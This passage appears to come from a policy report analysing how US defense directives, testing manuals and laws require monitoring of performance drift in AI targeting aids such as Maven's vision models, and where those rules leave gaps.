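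"Sufficient confidence" is weaker than the wording it replaced. Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the department had previously used the word "ensure" (Scharre 2023). The new wording is more realistic, since no test can rule out every error, but it isn't quantified. If a weapon makes no unintended engagements in 100 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate of unintended engagements is below about 3%. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but doesn't set any.

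Many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. Before fielding, the officials must confirm that a "monitoring regime" is in place to identify and address changes in the environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a drift monitor. The officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

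An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Moving a drone from desert to jungle could require one, depending on how broadly officials worded that approval. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive these reviews, including the check on the monitoring regime, but the owner would still have a general duty to monitor the weapon after fielding.

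The directive requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions. It also requires the commanders of US regional and functional headquarters to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, so a commander who learned that nobody had tested a drone in snow would have good grounds for not using it in snow. The directive doesn't name an official who has to withdraw a weapon whose detector has drifted.

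### The operational testing manual

Manual 5000.101 applies much more widely because it isn't limited to weapons. It covers AI-enabled systems the department buys through its normal acquisition process and some it obtains in other ways. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as Maven's vision models do, and excludes generative AI until test procedures mature.

The manual therefore covers only part of the Maven Smart System. Its procedures apply if a detector misses a launcher, but not if the detector finds the launcher and a large language model then leaves it out of a summary, even though the commander doesn't learn of the launcher in either case.

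The program manager must write a plan for maintaining the system after deployment, including the criteria for new operational tests. The program's test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment and list the measures testers will recheck as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The organisations that run the tests must "enable timely detection of data drift" and support ways of controlling the fielded system, such as automatic alerts or reverting to an earlier version.

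The measures must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions. The mediocre detector in the earlier invented example scored 99.4% on this measure. Each model also needs a "model card", a short document with test results in a variety of relevant conditions. A commander about to operate in snow could check the card for the model's accuracy in snow, if someone had tested it.

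The manual's best protection against coverage gaps is its requirement for an independent test dataset. The images in it can't overlap with the developers' training or test data, and the developers never see them. The dataset must include conditions unlike those in training, and it should grow over time. Testers must also consider whether compressing or converting a model for other hardware changes its performance.

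The rules on drift are much less specific. "Timely" could mean a day or a year. The manual doesn't set a maximum loss of recall, a minimum number of confirmed detections or an interval between checks. Leaving these out is partly sensible, because the harm from an error varies so much between uses. But it means a program manager under pressure to keep a system running also writes the conditions for re-testing it.

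One program might promise a new operational test if precision in any kind of terrain falls from 80% to 70%, measured on about 110 independently confirmed detections. Another might promise one "if performance changes significantly". Both could claim to follow the manual, but only the numerical trigger would force a decision. The operational test office reviews the plans of programs on its oversight list and could reject the vague version, but the manual doesn't give it the same role for other programs.

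The manual also does not specify who decides to revert or disengage a model. If each analyst can switch it off, one may stop using a bad model while another continues. Analysts who notice a problem have to wait if only the program office has that authority. A useful monitoring plan would establish who makes the decision before the model is fielded.

### What the guidebook and test frameworks add

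Programs often shrink or close their test teams once a system is in use. For AI, the developmental guidebook recommends that they keep the teams and tools and continue to fund them. It also recommends planning for repeated rounds of data collection, training and testing after fielding, since a revised model may need to be verified again.

CDAO's frameworks, as the guidebook summarises them, cover the model, its integration with other software and hardware, its human users, and operational testing. They define "performance drift" as a difference that develops between fielded performance and tested performance. This is broader than data drift, since possible causes include changes in the surroundings, frequent software updates, and a model that fits its training data too closely to do well in realistic conditions. An official report could therefore list a coverage gap as drift, even if only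 the model's location had changed.

The frameworks recommend releasing a model gradually, starting with limited functions or selected users, and measuring it continuously after deployment. They also recommend that testers and users agree on performance thresholds that trigger intervention. Involving users makes sense because they know which errors they can work around. For example, analysts might tolerate more false alarms on trucks but want the model withdrawn if it starts to mark ambulances as launchers.

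Users can become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, and may stop checking a reliable system. The frameworks therefore recommend evaluating users as well as the model after fielding. Testers should measure whether users' reliance on a system matches its performance in each condition. They should assess training with ordinary users rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, whose unusual skill can make a system look easier to use than it is.

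The frameworks also acknowledge that existing test methods aren't good enough. Those methods depend on testers being able to predict performance from a small number of test points, which they can't do with AI. AI systems need more testing in more conditions, and many programs lack the time, money or staff for it.

### Which rules apply to Maven

As a decision-support system, Maven is probably outside Directive 3000.09, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

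There is a reasonable argument against this reading. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to operators and rank them. Maven does much of this, and in the 2020 exercise its software sent a message to a rocket launcher after soldiers confirmed the target. If the software and the launcher count as one weapon system, the directive applies to both.

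The definition begins with weapon systems, however, so the software would have to be part of one. A shared map with more than 100,000 users, most of whom probably never direct a launcher, is hard to describe that way. Decision support therefore seems the better description. Oddly, the directive would then cover a detector in an armed drone but not an identical NGA copy used to advise an analyst. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the department's definitions at a time when there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

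Even if Maven counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, it would still be exempt from the senior reviews. But its owner would have to monitor it for unintended engagements, and the operational test office would give it closer attention.

| Text | Does it apply to Maven's vision models? | Who monitors | What they look for | What triggers new tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably only inside a weapon | The service or agency that owns the weapon | Risk of unintended engagements or interference | Changes in the design or surroundings |
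| Manual 5000.101 | Almost certainly | The program manager and test organisations | Precision, recall and mission results | Criteria that the program writes |
| Developmental guidebook | As advice | Government test teams | Drift and unexpected behaviour | Changes in performance or to the model |
| CDAO frameworks | As advice | Testers and users | Differences from tested performance | Thresholds that testers and users set |

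The manual covers AI-enabled systems in the department's acquisition process, so it almost certainly applies to NGA Maven, which became a program of record in 2023. It also covers NGA, which is a defense agency. According to *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the operational test office (DOT&E), the parent instruction applies to all parts of the department.

Problems could still arise because NGA develops vision models while the Super Intelligence Office owns the platform that displays detections. The manual requires testing each model with the rest of the system, so passing NGA's own tests isn't enough. For instance, an NGA update that slightly lowers all confidence scores could pass those tests but push real launchers below the platform's display threshold, so the platform would hide them.

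### Laws on model assessment

Congress has put a general duty to assess AI models into law. Section 1533 of the annual defense policy act, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires a standard framework for the whole department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | Duty |
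| --- | --- |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework, including performance standards and test procedures |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and support military operations or other department functions. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven almost certainly qualifies. It has far more than 500 users and supports military operations, and tampering with a platform that helped choose targets in Iran could clearly do serious harm. The user threshold could exclude a specialised detector that only 200 people use, even if it guides more dangerous decisions.

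The law requires an assessment by 2028 but doesn't explicitly require a repeat. A model could pass in the summer of 2027 and perform poorly the next winter. However, the framework has to include "time periods for validating" models, and the team could use that phrase to require a new assessment every year or after every move to a new theatre.

The team's head also runs the office that now owns the Maven Smart System. This creates a conflict of interest because the person responsible for delivering the platform will also lead the work on the standards for judging it. That person may well understand the system better than an outsider. The law makes the secretary responsible for carrying out the assessments, and the secretary could reduce the conflict by assigning Maven's assessments to independent testers.

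NGA has a separate duty because it is also an intelligence agency. Section 6602 requires the heads of such agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or develop, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Tracking implies repeated measurement, so this may be the closest thing in law to a drift-monitoring requirement for NGA's detectors. Section 6603 calls for testing standards. Lawfare says these cover common uses of AI, while Tech Policy Press links them to widely available public models. Under that narrower description, the standards would not cover a specialised military detector.

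Congress may add more requirements in the 2027 defense authorization act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require systems to give their human controllers adequate monitoring data and to record how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A section list from the House Armed Services Committee includes a similar reporting program for AI incidents and an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework".

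A shared record of incidents could help one headquarters learn from another's false alarms, though it would leave out any missed targets that nobody noticed.

By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act and the Senate committee had approved its own, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

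### The push for faster deployment

By contrast, Hegseth wrote in the January 2026 strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". In June, President Trump also directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

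The most specific deadline requires CDAO to make a model available to the forces within 30 days of its public release. This rule fits commercial models such as large language models, but a vision model that a contractor builds for Maven from classified imagery may never have a public release date. However, the Department of War also wants "rapid model updates across all echelons", which could easily include detectors.

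A new monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not in statute. Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive its clause on data drift, but not Section 1533, which is statute. The strategy doesn't exempt safety monitoring from waivers or require the board to publish its decisions, so a unit might not know that the board had waived a test for its model.

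Drift is one good reason to update models quickly, since delay keeps a failing model in use. The strategy calls for feedback "within days not years" and for updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Some delays can be removed without weakening any test, such as the maintenance schedules that held up the Navy's models before Project AMMO.

The measures of success are more worrying. CDAO has to track how quickly programs deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Hegseth said the speed measures would become benchmarks for programs across the department, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A manager who restricts a detector to clear weather lowers its usage figure but may improve the unit's decisions. The "mission impact" measure could capture that benefit if CDAO counts false detections and missed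 targets, but the strategy doesn't require it to.

Critics object to the standard for acceptable use as well as the pace. The strategy requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Defense One (2026) interprets this to mean that AI need meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force. The law of war still applies under that reading, but a military can use a detector with 50% precision lawfully, if people check its results carefully, and still use it badly.

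Money for independent testing is also shrinking. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, while the Senate committee's draft would give the office more work on autonomous weapons and AI. The Brennan Center had already described sharp cuts to department-wide testing of major weapons.

These cuts are more likely to weaken outside scrutiny than to stop tests of Maven, because the office mainly sets standards and reviews plans, while other organisations run many of the tests. A smaller staff would have less time to notice a vague re-testing trigger or ask why a test set contains no snow. Congress could also reject the request.

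Outside experts disagree about whether more traditional testing is the answer. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, recommended adapting test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems to make testing more efficient, since an uncrewed vehicle crash poses different risks to people than a crewed one. It also noted that technical scores may not match performance in operations, which is a reason to revise the measures as testers learn more.

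### How the rules would work in a first winter

Suppose a headquarters receives a Maven detector that passed its tests in clear weather. When snow arrives in December, analysts start to notice that the detector is missing vehicles.

If the program's monitoring plan lists snow as a change that triggers new tests, the manual supports a quick response. Testers can run the detector on snowy images in the independent dataset while the program limits its use or returns to an earlier version. If the plan lists only new sensors and software, snow may never formally trigger new tests, and the response depends on whether analysts complain and someone acts on their complaints. Section 1533 wouldn't help this winter, because the department has until January 2028 to finish its assessments.

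The manual can require a monitoring plan without providing the engineers or ground truth that a distant headquarters needs to carry it out. The 18th Airborne Corps, by contrast, had engineers close at hand and a contractor to test its software.

The same detector could face stricter limits in an autonomous armed drone. If officials had approved the drone only for desert operations, using it in snow could fall outside that approval, and the commander would have to stop using it in those conditions until a new review or a waiver. Analysts at the headquarters could keep using the detector through the winter without breaking the directive, and they might pass its detections to a unit with rocket launchers.
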